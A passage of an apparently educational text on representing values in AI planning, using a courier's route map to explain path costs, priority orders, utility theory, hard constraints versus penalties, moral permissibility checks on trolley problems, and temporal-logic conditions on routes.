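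5 × 0.9 − (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 1.061,

and circling for ever is worth 1.061/(1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 3.09. Going straight to G is worth −3.439 + 0.9⁴R. The courier therefore delivers the parcel if R is more than about 10, and otherwise circles for ever. (Leaving after a few loops is never better than both, because the courier faces the same choice on each return to S.) With γ = 0.99, R has to be more than about 31.

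A *finite horizon* limits the length of the trip. If the courier has to be at G within 12 minutes, the best plan is to go round the loop twice and arrive at the last moment. The state now has to include the time remaining, because the best action at S depends on it. With at least 8 minutes left, the courier should go to D, and with less than that to A. The problem also has to require delivery by the deadline. If costs merely stop being counted after 12 minutes, the courier does best to spend all 12 on the loop.

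### Worst steps and probabilities

All these costs are sums, and the planner looks for the smallest sum. Other preferences combine the steps of a route differently. *Let a Thousand Flowers Bloom* (2024) gives the example of a journey with a refill at every stop, where the fuel tank only has to be large enough for the longest stretch between stops. On a route with low bridges, the lowest bridge limits how tall the vehicle can be.

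Suppose the bridges on both streets through B are 4 metres high and all other bridges are 3 metres high. Suppose also that each street is open with probability 0.9 on the route through A, 0.95 on the route through B and 0.8 on the route through C.

| What the courier wants | Value of a route | Better value | Best route from S |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least total time | Sum of the minutes | Lower | A, 4 minutes |
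| The shortest longest street | Maximum of the minutes | Lower | A, 2 minutes |
| Room for the tallest load | Minimum of the bridge heights | Higher | B, 4 metres |
| The best chance that every street is open | Product of the probabilities | Higher | B, 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90 |

Taking the negative logarithm of each probability turns the last row back into ordinary path costs, because the product of the probabilities is largest when the sum of their negative logarithms is smallest.

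Mohri's *Semiring Frameworks and Algorithms for Shortest-Distance Problems* treats all of these as one problem. The operation ⊗ combines the steps along a path, and ⊕ combines alternative paths, which in the table means picking the better one. The values and the two operations form a *semiring* if they meet these conditions.

- ⊕ is associative and commutative, and has an identity z, which is the value of having no route at all.
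- ⊗ is associative and has an identity e, which is the value of staying put.
- Combining anything with z by ⊗ gives z.
- ⊗ distributes over ⊕, so that a ⊗ (b ⊕ c) = (a ⊗ b) ⊕ (a ⊗ c), and likewise from the other side.

For travel times, ⊗ is addition, ⊕ is the minimum, z is infinity and e is 0 minutes.

Mohri gives one algorithm that works for any semiring in which ⊗ is also commutative and going round a cycle more than some fixed number of times makes no further difference. Bellman–Ford is a special case.

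The simplest way to meet the condition on cycles is for staying put to be at least as good as any loop, so that e ⊕ a = e for every value a. Griffin (2013), in *Algebraic Path Problems with applications to Internet Routing*, a set of lecture notes, proves in a few lines that loops then never pay. Let p be the value of the route up to a loop, l the value of the loop and q the value of the rest. Choosing between the route without the loop and the route with it gives

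(p ⊗ q) ⊕ (p ⊗ l ⊗ q) = p ⊗ (e ⊕ l) ⊗ q = p ⊗ q,

which is the route without it. For bridges and probabilities the condition always holds, since driving in a circle can't raise the lowest bridge or make a street more likely to be open. For travel times it says that min(0, a) = 0, which is false for the loop through D, where a = −1.

### Priority orders and distributivity

Griffin's proof relies on distributivity in its first step, and any algorithm that keeps only the best value for each state relies on it too. For travel times, distributivity means that a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c), so adding the same street to two routes can't change which of them is quicker. In a later version of the same notes, Griffin (2019) explains the two sides of the equation by where the choice is made. On the left, the choice is made at the place further along the route, and only the better continuation is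 passed back. On the right, both continuations are passed back, and the choice is made at the earlier place. Distributivity guarantees that both methods give the same travel time.

A *priority order*, also called a lexicographic order, can violate it. Such an order compares routes by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. Suppose the courier wants the route with the highest clearance and, if several tie, the quickest of those.

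- From S, the route through B has a clearance of 4 metres and takes 8 minutes, while the one through A has 3 metres and takes 4 minutes. The courier prefers B.
- From E, the courier first has to drive to S, which takes 2 minutes and passes under a 3-metre bridge. Both routes now have a clearance of 3 metres. The one through A takes 6 minutes and the one through B takes 10, so the courier prefers A.

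If the planner has saved only the best route from S, it sends the courier from E through B and wastes 4 minutes.

The same mistake can occur in internet routing. In *Routing on multiple optimality criteria* (APNIC, 2020), João Sobrinho of the University of Lisbon gives an example in which a router advertises its highest-capacity path to its neighbour but not a shorter one. The link between the two routers limits both paths to the same capacity, so the data takes a path of length 8 instead of one of length 5 with no gain in capacity.

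Sobrinho's remedy is to keep both paths whenever one has more capacity and the other is shorter. At S on the courier's map, the planner would save the routes through A and B and drop the one through C, which has the same clearance as the route through A but takes longer. At E it could then find the route through A. However, the lists of saved routes can become very long on a large map.

Swapping the two criteria also removes the problem. If the courier wants the quickest route and uses clearance only to break ties, keeping one route per state is safe. Gurney and Griffin's *Lexicographic products in metarouting* builds on a theorem by Saitô that explains why. When each criterion gives a total order, adding a step never reverses a preference in the combined order if and only if two conditions hold.

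1. Adding a step never reverses a preference by either criterion taken separately.
2. Either the first criterion keeps different values different whenever the same step is added to both, or the second makes all values equal after any step.

Travel time satisfies the second condition as a first criterion, because paths of 4 and 8 minutes still differ after adding 2 minutes to each. Clearance doesn't, because paths with clearances of 3 and 4 metres both have a clearance of 3 after passing under a 3-metre bridge. The second criterion then breaks the tie, and it may favour the path that had less clearance before the bridge.

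Kappé, Arbab and Talcott (2016) met the same restriction in *A Compositional Framework for Preference-Aware Agents* when designing a patrolling robot for which completing the patrol had priority over staying on the path. They had to exclude some pairs of values to keep distributivity, and this makes some kinds of preference unsuitable as the top priority.

When both criteria are sums, a large enough weight on the first can turn a priority order into an ordinary path cost. If the courier wants first to disturb as few people as possible and then to be quick, the path cost can be the travel time in minutes plus 100 for each person disturbed. The routes through A, B and C then have path costs of 1,004, 808 and 410, so the courier goes through C. A weight of 100 is large enough on this map because the travel times of the direct routes differ by at most 6 minutes.

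### Why chance calls for more than a ranking

If the result of every action is certain, a planner only needs to know the order of the outcomes. When results depend on chance, the order is not enough. *Values*, a web page on the theory of agents, gives the case of an agent that can go left, which changes nothing, or right, which leads to either a good outcome or a bad one. The agent prefers the good outcome to no change, and no change to the bad outcome, but this ranking doesn't settle whether the good outcome is worth the risk. *Preference*, a textbook section, calls preferences *ordinal* if only their order matters and *cardinal* if their size matters too.

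Suppose there may be roadworks at A, so the route through A takes 4 minutes with probability 0.8 and 20 minutes otherwise. The route through B always takes 8 minutes. One courier wants to minimise the average travel time, while another minimises the average squared time because long delays are especially bad.

| Courier's cost | Through A | Through B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.2 | 8 | A |
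| Minutes squared | 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 400 = 92.8 | 64 | B |

Both couriers rank 4 minutes above 8 and 8 above 20, yet they choose different routes. A third courier whose only goal is to arrive within 5 minutes would go through A, however unlikely the 4-minute trip was, because the route through B cannot meet that goal. Wellman and Doyle point out more generally that achieving a goal need not improve expected utility, because it can have other consequences.

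By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, from the 1940s, an agent's choices under risk can be described by a single number for each outcome if its preferences meet four conditions. These preferences are between *lotteries*, which are sets of outcomes with stated probabilities.

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
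- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers L to M, this doesn't change when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery N.

If all four hold, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

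The theorem also gives a way to measure utilities. We can assign a utility of 1 to arriving in 4 minutes and 0 to arriving in 20 minutes. The utility of arriving in 8 minutes is then the probability p at which the courier is indifferent between arriving in 8 minutes for certain and a gamble that gives 4 minutes with probability p and 20 minutes otherwise. For the first courier p is 0.75, and for the second it is 0.875. The gamble on the roadworks has a probability of 0.8, which is high enough for the first courier but not for the second. Differences in utility can now be compared too. Cutting the trip from 20 minutes to 8 is worth three times as much to the first courier as cutting it from 8 to 4, and seven times as much to the second.

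Independence for lotteries is roughly analogous to distributivity for paths. Both rule out preferences that reverse when the same thing is added to both options, as the preference between A and B did at E.

Continuity rules out strict priorities. Suppose a courier would never accept any extra risk of losing the parcel to save time. Continuity requires some gamble between arriving in 4 minutes and losing the parcel to be as good as arriving in 8 minutes for certain, but this courier rejects every such gamble, however small the risk. A large weight on losing the parcel can no longer represent this preference, because with any finite weight, a small enough risk of loss is worth taking to save 4 minutes.

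Even when a utility function exists, it may not be expressible as a sum of costs on the graph's edges. The first courier's cost is such a sum, because the expected total time is the sum of the expected minutes on each street, but the second courier's is not, since (2 + 2)² is 16 while 2² + 2² is 8. For the second courier, each further minute adds more to the cost the longer the trip has already taken, so a planner that works street by street has to include the elapsed time in the state.

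## When do values call for constraints instead of costs?

A path cost that combines travel time with disturbance needs an exchange rate between them, such as the earlier 100 minutes per person, which gave disturbance priority. At a rate of λ minutes per person, the courier minimises time + λ × disturbance. But one of the three routes on the courier's map is never the best, whatever λ is.

### A route that no exchange rate selects

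One route *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The routes that no other route dominates form the *Pareto front*. The route through A takes 4 minutes and disturbs 10 people, the route through B takes 8 minutes and disturbs 8, and the route through C takes 10 minutes and disturbs 4. Each slower route disturbs fewer people, so all three are on the front. Going round the loop before heading through A takes 8 minutes and still disturbs 10 people, so the direct route through A dominates it.

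| Route | Weighted cost | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 4 + 10λ | 9 | 14 | 24 |
| Through B | 8 + 8λ | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Through C | 10 + 4λ | 12 | 14 | 18 |

B beats A only if 8 + 8λ is less than 4 + 10λ, which requires λ to be more than 2. It beats C only if λ is less than 0.5. No value of λ meets both conditions, so the courier never takes B. It takes A when λ is below 1 and C when λ is above 1.

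A graph with minutes on one axis and people on the other shows why. A and C lie on the straight line where minutes and people add up to 14. B's total is 16, so it lies on the far side of that line from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler outwards from the origin at a fixed angle until it touches a point. At any angle, the ruler touches A or C before B.

The problem comes from the constant exchange rate, and other kinds of cost can avoid it. If the courier adds nothing for the first eight people and 3 minutes for each one after that, A costs 10, B costs 8 and C costs 10, so B has the lowest cost.

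The rule "disturb at most 8 people, then be quick" also selects B, because A disturbs too many people and B is quicker than C. The limit is a *hard constraint*, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, regardless of its other merits. Such a limit can select any route on the front if it is set at the number of people that route disturbs. Any quicker route within the limit would dominate that route, and nothing dominates a route on the front.

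A hard limit also has drawbacks. It would exclude a route that disturbed nine people even if it took only one minute. Disturbing fewer people than the limit allows makes no difference to the choice, so the courier would still take B if another route took 9 minutes and disturbed nobody. A limit therefore suits a value that has a real threshold, such as a legal maximum, better than one where every additional person matters about equally.

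### A limit on the average

Suppose the limit of 8 only has to hold on average over many deliveries. The courier can then take A two times in three and C otherwise. This disturbs an average of (2 × 10 + 4)/3 = 8 people per delivery and takes an average of (2 × 4 + 10)/3 = 6 minutes, which is 2 minutes faster than B. But it disturbs 10 people on two deliveries out of three.

The method of *Lagrange multipliers* gives the same 6 minutes. It replaces the limit with a price λ, which can't be negative, on each person above 8 and a refund at the same rate for each person below 8:

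L(λ) = min over routes of [time + λ(disturbance − 8)].

The penalty on a permitted route is zero or negative, so L(λ) can't exceed the time of the quickest permitted route. Each λ therefore gives a lower bound on that time. The totals are 4 + 2λ for A, 8 for B and 10 − 4λ for C. The smallest total is the lower bound, and it is highest at λ = 1, where A and C both total 6. The quickest permitted route, B, takes 8 minutes. The 2-minute difference is the *duality gap*. It disappears if the courier may mix routes, because a mixture of A and C can meet the constraint on average with an average time of 6 minutes.

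Setting λ to exactly 1 doesn't enforce the limit, since A and C then tie and the courier could take A every day. One remedy is for the courier to add a small multiple of (disturbance − 8) to λ after each delivery. A trip through A then raises λ by two small steps, and a trip through C lowers it by four. Since the courier takes A whenever λ is below 1 and C whenever it is above, λ stays close to 1, and over time the courier takes A twice as often as C.

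A *constrained MDP* extends this to problems with many states and chance outcomes. It is an MDP with a limit on the expected total of some second cost. Its policies may be *randomised*, which means that they give a probability for each action in a state instead of a single action. The planner can find the best one by linear programming, with the frequency of each action in each state as the unknowns. For the courier, the unknowns are the shares x of deliveries through A, B and C:

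- Minimise 4x_A + 8x_B + 10x_C.
- The shares must add up to 1, and 10x_A + 8x_B + 4x_C must be at most 8.

The solution is x_A = 2/3 and x_C = 1/3. If an ordinary MDP has an optimal policy, it has a deterministic one. Adding a single limit on an average can make randomness necessary, though in a finite problem the agent needs it in at most one state.

The courier can also avoid the randomness by planning several deliveries together. If three deliveries may disturb at most 24 people in total, the best plan is to take A twice and C once, in any order, which takes 18 minutes. Three trips through B would disturb the same number of people but take 24 minutes.

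Whether this is an acceptable way to meet the limit of 8 depends on which value the limit expresses. If it is meant to control exhaust fumes that build up over a month, a cleaner trip makes up for a dirtier one. But if it protects people's sleep, a quiet night at C doesn't help the ten people awake at A, so the limit has to hold for every delivery.

### Searching under a constraint

The simplest way to enforce a constraint is to delete the states or actions that violate it. If the courier may not disturb more than eight people at any one place, the planner removes A from the map and searches the rest. The straight-line heuristic remains admissible because removing streets cannot shorten the true distances. But deletion works only if the planner can recognise a violation from a single state or action.

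Like a deadline, a limit on a total requires more information in the state. In the three-delivery example, the right street to take from the depot depends on how many deliveries remain and how much of the allowance is left. The policy for the last delivery is as follows.

| People left in the allowance | Route for the last delivery |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | Through A |
| 8 or 9 | Through B |
| 4 to 7 | Through C |
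| Fewer than 4 | None |

With seven places, 25 possible values for the remaining allowance and up to three deliveries to go, the enlarged graph has at most 7 × 25 × 3 = 525 states. This is easy to search, but the number of states grows with the allowance. An allowance of a billion takes only ten digits to write down, so a problem with a short description can have a very large graph.

No known method avoids this growth in every case. Suppose a road has n stretches, with a choice of two streets for each. For stretch i, the noisy street takes 1 minute and disturbs aᵢ people, while the quiet one takes 1 + aᵢ minutes and disturbs nobody. Let the aᵢ add up to 2H. Each aᵢ counts towards either the minutes or the people, so a route that takes at most n + H minutes and disturbs at most H people exists if and only if some of the aᵢ add up to H. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two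 parts with equal sums is NP-complete. Finding the shortest path under a budget is therefore NP-hard, and unless P = NP, no algorithm can always do it in time polynomial in the length of the input.

The Pareto front for the same road can be large. If the aᵢ are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each of the 2ⁿ routes disturbs a different number of people, and for every route the extra minutes and the number of people disturbed add up to 2ⁿ − 1. A route that disturbs fewer people therefore takes longer, so no route dominates another and all of them are on the front. Three stretches give 8 routes, and thirty give more than a billion.

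In practice, planners do better than this. As in Sobrinho's routing example, they can discard any partial route that another route to the same state dominates. They can also use the Lagrange price as a heuristic, because replacing the limit with a price relaxes the problem. On the courier's map, this gives a lower bound of 6 minutes, compared with 4 if the limit is ignored and a true time of 8. If a slightly slower route is good enough, planners can round the travel times and find, in polynomial time, a route that stays within the budget and takes at most 1% longer than the fastest route that does.

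Another approach is to write the whole plan as one logical formula. According to Rintanen's *Planning and SAT* (2021), Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed this in 1992, but it attracted little interest until 1996, when they showed that it could compete with other planning methods. SAT is short for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true.

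1. Choose a number of actions, t, and introduce a true-or-false variable for each fact at each moment from 0 to t, such as "at A at time 1".
2. Require the initial facts to hold at time 0 and the goal to hold at time t.
3. For each pair of consecutive moments, require some action to account for the change. Its precondition holds, its effects follow and, as in STRIPS, everything else stays the same.
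4. Give the formula to a general-purpose solver. If it finds an assignment that makes the formula true, read off the plan. Otherwise try another t.

The formula for a given t has a solution exactly when a plan with t actions exists. On the courier's map, the formula for t = 1 has no solution because no street runs from S to G, and the formula for t = 2 has three solutions.

Constraints are easy to add because each one is another clause. "Never at A" removes one of the three solutions. The solver may then return either B or C, because the formula doesn't yet limit time. Adding "at most 8 minutes in total" leaves only B, and replacing 8 with 7 leaves no solution. A clause can apply to any moment in the plan, and the solver doesn't have to work through the plan in order.

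Rintanen reports that adding redundant clauses can also speed up the solver enormously. An example is a clause stating that the courier is never in two places at once, which the formula already implies. In the worst case the formula is exponentially larger than the problem, because the plan may have to be exponentially long, but most practical problems have much shorter plans.

Answer set planning, a related method, uses logic programs instead of formulas. *Answer Set Planning* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2022) describes its two kinds of constraint. An integrity constraint eliminates every plan that violates it. A weak constraint has a weight and may have a priority level, and the solver minimises the total weight of the violations, starting with the highest level. One program can therefore include both "never at A" and "prefer fewer minutes".

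### Checking plans against duties

Many moral rules are stated as prohibitions, so hard constraints are a natural way to represent them. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) takes this approach. As with the courier's limit, an agent maximises expected utility only among the actions that its other ethical principles allow.

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) shows how to check a finished plan against several such principles. Its model assigns a number to every action and every fact, with negative numbers for those that are morally bad. A plan's utility is the sum of the numbers for the facts in its final state. The paper uses this model to state each principle as a precise condition.

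- **Deontology:** no action in the plan is bad in itself.
- **Utilitarianism:** no reachable state has higher utility than the plan's final state.
- **Do no harm:** every bad fact in the final state would still be there if the agent had skipped any of the plan's actions, in any combination.
- **Asimovian principle:** no other plan would have avoided any bad fact in the final state. The name refers to Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which also forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction.
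- **Do no instrumental harm:** no bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal. A fact is a means if deleting it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would make the goal fail.
- **Double effect:** the plan satisfies deontology and does no instrumental harm, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and its final state has positive utility.

They tested these definitions on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path.

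| Principle | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Utilitarianism | Permissible | Permissible |
| Do no harm | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Asimovian | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible |

Some of these verdicts follow directly from the model's inputs. Deontology forbids pushing and allows pulling because the model gives pushing a value of −1 and pulling a value of 0. The verdict on instrumental harm depends on the causal structure. The five would survive even if pulling the lever didn't kill the man on the side track, but the trolley would kill the five if pushing the man didn't leave him "dead on the track".

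But "dead on the track" combines two facts, and the verdict depends on treating them as one. If the model records the man's position and his death separately, deleting his death leaves him on the track, where he still stops the trolley. His death is then no longer a means to the goal, so the plan does no instrumental harm by this definition. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. A planner with this rule could reach opposite verdicts on the same act, depending on whether its model records the two facts together or separately.

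Only deontology works like deleting streets from a map, and checking it takes a single pass through the plan. Doing no harm is harder to check because it can require skipping several actions together, and the result depends on which ones are skipped. Suppose something bad is true at the start, one action removes it and a later action brings it back. Skipping both leaves the harm in place, but skipping only the later one prevents it, so the plan fails the test. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ combinations to consider, and Lindner and colleagues prove that the check is co-NP-complete, as are those for instrumental harm and double effect. Checking utilitarianism or the Asimovian principle is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself, because it requires searching for better plans.

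Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, had already proposed adding a similar check on top of an existing system, which can be a planner, a neural network or something else, as long as it exposes a few parameters of its model. According to Lindner and colleagues, the 2017 paper's definition of a means doesn't cover cases in which several actions cause something only in combination.

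Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *States, Goals and Values*, attach values to the edges of the graph. Each transition promotes, demotes or leaves unchanged each of the agent's values. They use transitions instead of states because a state's effect on a value can depend on what came before it. For example, having 100 in the bank promotes wealth only for someone who had less before. The agent then looks for arguments for and against an action. One objection to an action that promotes one value may be that it demotes another, and the agent's ranking of its values determines whether the objection succeeds.

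These values can have thresholds. A *maximiser* always prefers more of a value, while a *satisficer* stops caring about it once it reaches a set level. An employee who is a satisficer about leisure and a maximiser about money accepts extra hours as long as enough free time remains, then refuses even if the pay goes up. Similarly, the rule that selects B makes the courier a satisficer about disturbance, with a threshold of eight people, and a maximiser about speed.

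### When no plan satisfies every rule

A common objection to hard constraints is that an agent may be unable to meet all of them. For example, if the courier's goals of arriving within 5 minutes and disturbing at most nine people both become hard constraints, no route is permitted. In both trolley problems, the Asimovian principle forbids acting, because that kills one person who would otherwise live, and also forbids doing nothing, because that lets five people die. An agent that accepts only permitted plans then has no plan, even though it must still either act or do nothing.

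One reply is to restrict the rules to what the agent causes. Doing nothing always satisfies the do-no-harm principle, since an agent that takes no actions has none it could have skipped to prevent harm. Rules of this kind can't conflict with each other in a way that leaves the agent no permitted option, but they can still conflict with its goal. Every route on the courier's map disturbs somebody, so if that counts as a lasting harm in the model, the courier has to stay at the depot. If the parcel contains medicine that a patient needs, staying there is permissible only because the principle doesn't cover harm that the courier merely allows.

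Another reply is to rank the rules. Grandi, Lorini and Parker, in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, treat values as conditions that a whole plan meets or fails, and put them in order of priority. In their example, a childcare robot hands out toys to two children. The top priority is that each child gets at least one toy, the second is that nobody takes a toy from anyone else, and the third is that both children have the same number. The robot can satisfy all of these with two toys, but if it has only one, the best plan is to give it to one of the children. If equality came first, the best plan would be for the robot to keep the toy.

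Ranking the values ensures that the robot can act, but it doesn't show which ranking is right. It also may not settle which plan is better. Giving the toy to Adam and giving it to Beth satisfy different values at the top level, and neither plan satisfies all the values that the other does. Grandi and colleagues offer two ways to compare plans. One leaves such plans unranked. The other counts how many values each plan satisfies at each level, which makes these two plans equal. Counting allows the plans to be compared by assuming that all values at the same level matter equally.

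A designer can also turn some of the constraints into soft goals, with a penalty for breaking each one. The agent then breaks whichever rule has the lowest penalty. This makes sense for a delivery deadline, but doing it to a rule against killing removes the guarantee that the agent won't kill. It helps to know which rules conflict before deciding which to relax. Many SAT solvers can identify a conflict by returning a subset of the clauses that has no solution on its own, such as those for the 5-minute deadline and the limit of nine people.

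### Absolute rules and small risks

Absolute rules are also hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that driving down any street carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing a pedestrian. If the courier may never do anything that might kill someone, every street is off limits. The same rule would prohibit almost everything people do, because almost all of it carries some such risk.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a similar case. Two trains run on separate circular tracks that pass through the same narrow tunnel, and they crash if both are in it at once. Each train values progress and safety. If both rank safety first, they get stuck waiting at the tunnel, since both might enter at the same time. A signalling system, a convention about who goes first, or a train impatient enough to disregard safety would solve this. The trains could also rely on knowing each other's values. If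 train A counts entering the tunnel as progress only when train B is away, and B knows this, B can safely go first.

Signals and conventions remove the risk, so the trains can move without any need to decide how much safety to give up for progress. But the courier can't remove every risk of an accident.

Judging plans by their worst outcome doesn't solve the problem. Grandi and colleagues define a pessimistic agent, which compares plans by the worst result that other agents' actions could produce. If a courier reasons this way about accidents, every street has the same worst result, which is that someone is killed. The courier can still choose between streets on other grounds, but treats a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone the same as a one-in-ten risk.

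A more common reply is to prohibit only risks above some threshold, such as 1 in 100,000 per plan. Each delivery uses two streets, so its risk is about 2 in a million, which the rule permits. But a plan with ten deliveries has a risk of about 2 in 100,000, which the rule forbids. Whether the same driving is permissible therefore depends on how somebody divides it into plans. A yearly risk allowance would remove this inconsistency, with the remaining allowance recorded in the state as before. But somebody would then have to justify the length of the period, and the courier might have to refuse a safe delivery in December because of driving done in March.

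Treating risk as a cost avoids thresholds. If a death counts as 10 million minutes, the risk on each delivery adds 20 minutes to its cost, however the deliveries are grouped. But this also makes it acceptable to kill someone for certain if doing so saves more than 10 million minutes in total, which an absolute rule is supposed to exclude.

Double effect offers a compromise. A fatal accident is not a means to delivering the parcel, since the parcel would arrive without it, so the rule against instrumental harm doesn't forbid driving. The courier must still weigh the risk against the benefit. The definitions by Lindner and colleagues assume that every result is certain, so they would need to replace the utility of the final state with an expected utility. The courier could then accept small risks of accidents and still refuse to kill someone as a means to an end. The compromise doesn't settle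 whether to allow a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of needing somebody's death as a means. A rule that forbids the plan at any probability faces the original objection again, and one that allows it below some probability faces the objection to thresholds.

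## What if the value lies in the route rather than the end state?

Suppose every courier who passes D has to promise a neighbour there to deliver the parcel by way of C. A courier who has gone round the loop past D and is back at S should go through C, which takes 10 minutes. A courier at S who hasn't passed D should go through A, which takes 4. Both are at the same place with the same parcel and the same address. Any rule based on location alone sends them the same way, so either the first courier breaks a promise or the second wastes 6 minutes.

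Planners usually rely on the *Markov property*, which means the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next. The travel times still have this property, because a street takes the same time whatever happened earlier, but the courier's values now depend on earlier parts of the route that the current state doesn't record.

As with the call at B, the repair is to record the missing fact in the state. Each of the seven places becomes two states, "promised" and "not promised", which makes 14. Arriving at D moves the courier into the "promised" copy of the map, and arriving at C keeps the promise and moves the courier back. G counts as a goal state only in the "not promised" copy. The distance to goal from S is then 10 minutes with the promise and 4 without it, and a single policy gives the right street in both cases. (The courier can reach only 11 of the 14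 states. Nobody can be at D or E without a promise, or at C with one.)

With thirty yes-or-no facts of this kind to record, the seven places become 7 × 2³⁰ states, or about 7.5 billion.

### Writing conditions on a route

A designer can make the copies by hand, but it is usually easier to write down the condition and let a program work out what to remember. *Initial States and Goals*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes achievement goals, which must hold at the end of a plan, from maintenance goals, which must hold in every state along the way, and transient goals, which must hold at some point in the plan. Temporal logic can express all three and combine them.

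In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi describe a version of linear temporal logic for finite *traces*. A trace is a sequence of moments, each with a list of the facts that are true then. The logic adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not".

- **Next φ:** there is a next moment, and φ holds then.
- **φ until ψ:** ψ holds now or at some later moment, and φ holds at every moment before that.
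- **Eventually φ:** φ holds now or later. This is short for "true until φ".
- **Always φ:** φ holds from now to the end. This is short for "not eventually not φ".

| What the courier wants | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never drive through A | always not A |
| Call at B on the way | eventually B |
| Visit C before arriving at G | (not G) until C |
| Keep any promise made at D | always (if D, then eventually C) |

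Some formulas mean something different on a finite trace. On an endless trip, "always eventually S" means that the courier keeps coming back to the depot. On a finite trip, it means only that the trip ends at the depot, because "eventually S" must still hold at the last moment, when no later visit can make it true. "Eventually always S" also means this on a finite trip.

The logic also can't count in cycles, so no formula can require, for example, that the courier go round the loop an even number of times. Regular expressions can express such requirements, and De Giacomo and Vardi propose an extended logic that includes them. Deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete with or without the extension.

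### From a formula to extra states

A program can translate each of these formulas into a *finite automaton*, which has a fixed list of positions and a rule for moving between them at each step of the trace. The automaton for the promise works as follows.

1. It starts in the position "clear".
2. When the courier is at D, it moves to "owing".
3. When the courier is at C, it moves to "clear".
4. At any other place it stays where it is.

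A trace satisfies the formula if the automaton ends in "clear". The planner pairs each place with each position of the automaton and searches the graph of pairs, using the same algorithms as before. The 7 × 2 = 14 pairs are the 14 states above. A courier with an errand at D now finds S→D→E→S→C→G, which takes 14 minutes. This plan passes through S twice but never repeats a pair.

The number of positions can be much larger. If the courier may make thirty separate promises and keep them in any order, the automaton needs 2³⁰ positions to track which ones are open.

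Bacchus and colleagues were studying automatic translations of this kind in 1996, according to *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards* (2013). *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) identifies the main question as how to add as little to the state as possible. Haskell's *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) answers this for problems with a finite horizon by merging two histories if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they remain equivalent after any further step that they share. Under Haskell's assumptions, the merged histories give the smallest memory that lets the agent evaluate plans one step at a time. For example, if the minutes already spent don't matter, a courier needs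 the same memory after going round the loop once as after going round it five times.

Designers often want to penalize a plan for violating a condition on the route instead of ruling the plan out. PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, has allowed this since PDDL3. The designer names each condition as a *preference* and sets the penalty for violating it. The 2006 International Planning Competition had a separate track for such problems.

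In reinforcement learning, a *reward machine* is an automaton with a similar purpose that also outputs a reward at every step. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) traces it to work by Toro Icarte and colleagues in 2018. The simplest learning method in *Reward Machines* (2020) treats each pair of environment state and machine position as one state. Suppose the machine deducts 1 point per minute, and another p points if the courier reaches G while the machine is in the position "owing". Going through A saves 6 minutes, so after passing D the courier breaks the promise if p is less than 6 and keeps it if p is more than 6. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) replaces the true-or-false verdict with a number that its monitors update at every step.

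### Ranking plans by how they unfold

People rarely have a numerical value ready for every condition, but they may know they like one option a little better than a second and much better than a third. Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011) designed a four-layer language for such preferences in *Specifying and computing preferred plans*.

1. A *trajectory property* is a temporal formula that a plan satisfies or doesn't, such as "always at home".
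2. An *atomic preference* lists alternatives from best to worst, each with a number from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst). A plan gets the number of the first alternative it satisfies, or 1 if it satisfies none.
3. A *general preference* combines these with "and", which takes the worst number, "or", which takes the best, or a condition. If the condition is false, the plan gets 0.
4. An *aggregated preference* compares plans on several general preferences at once, by priority, by sum or by a rule called leximin.

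In their example, Claire wants to end the evening at home and fed. She prefers spaghetti (0) to pizza (0.4) and pizza to crêpes (0.5). To save time and effort, she would most like to order in (0), then cook without leaving home (0.2), then eat at a restaurant (0.7), and last, cook after a trip to the shop (0.9).

| Plan | Food | Time | Food "and" time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook crêpes at home | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
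| Shop, then cook spaghetti | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Eat spaghetti at a restaurant | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Order in pizza | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

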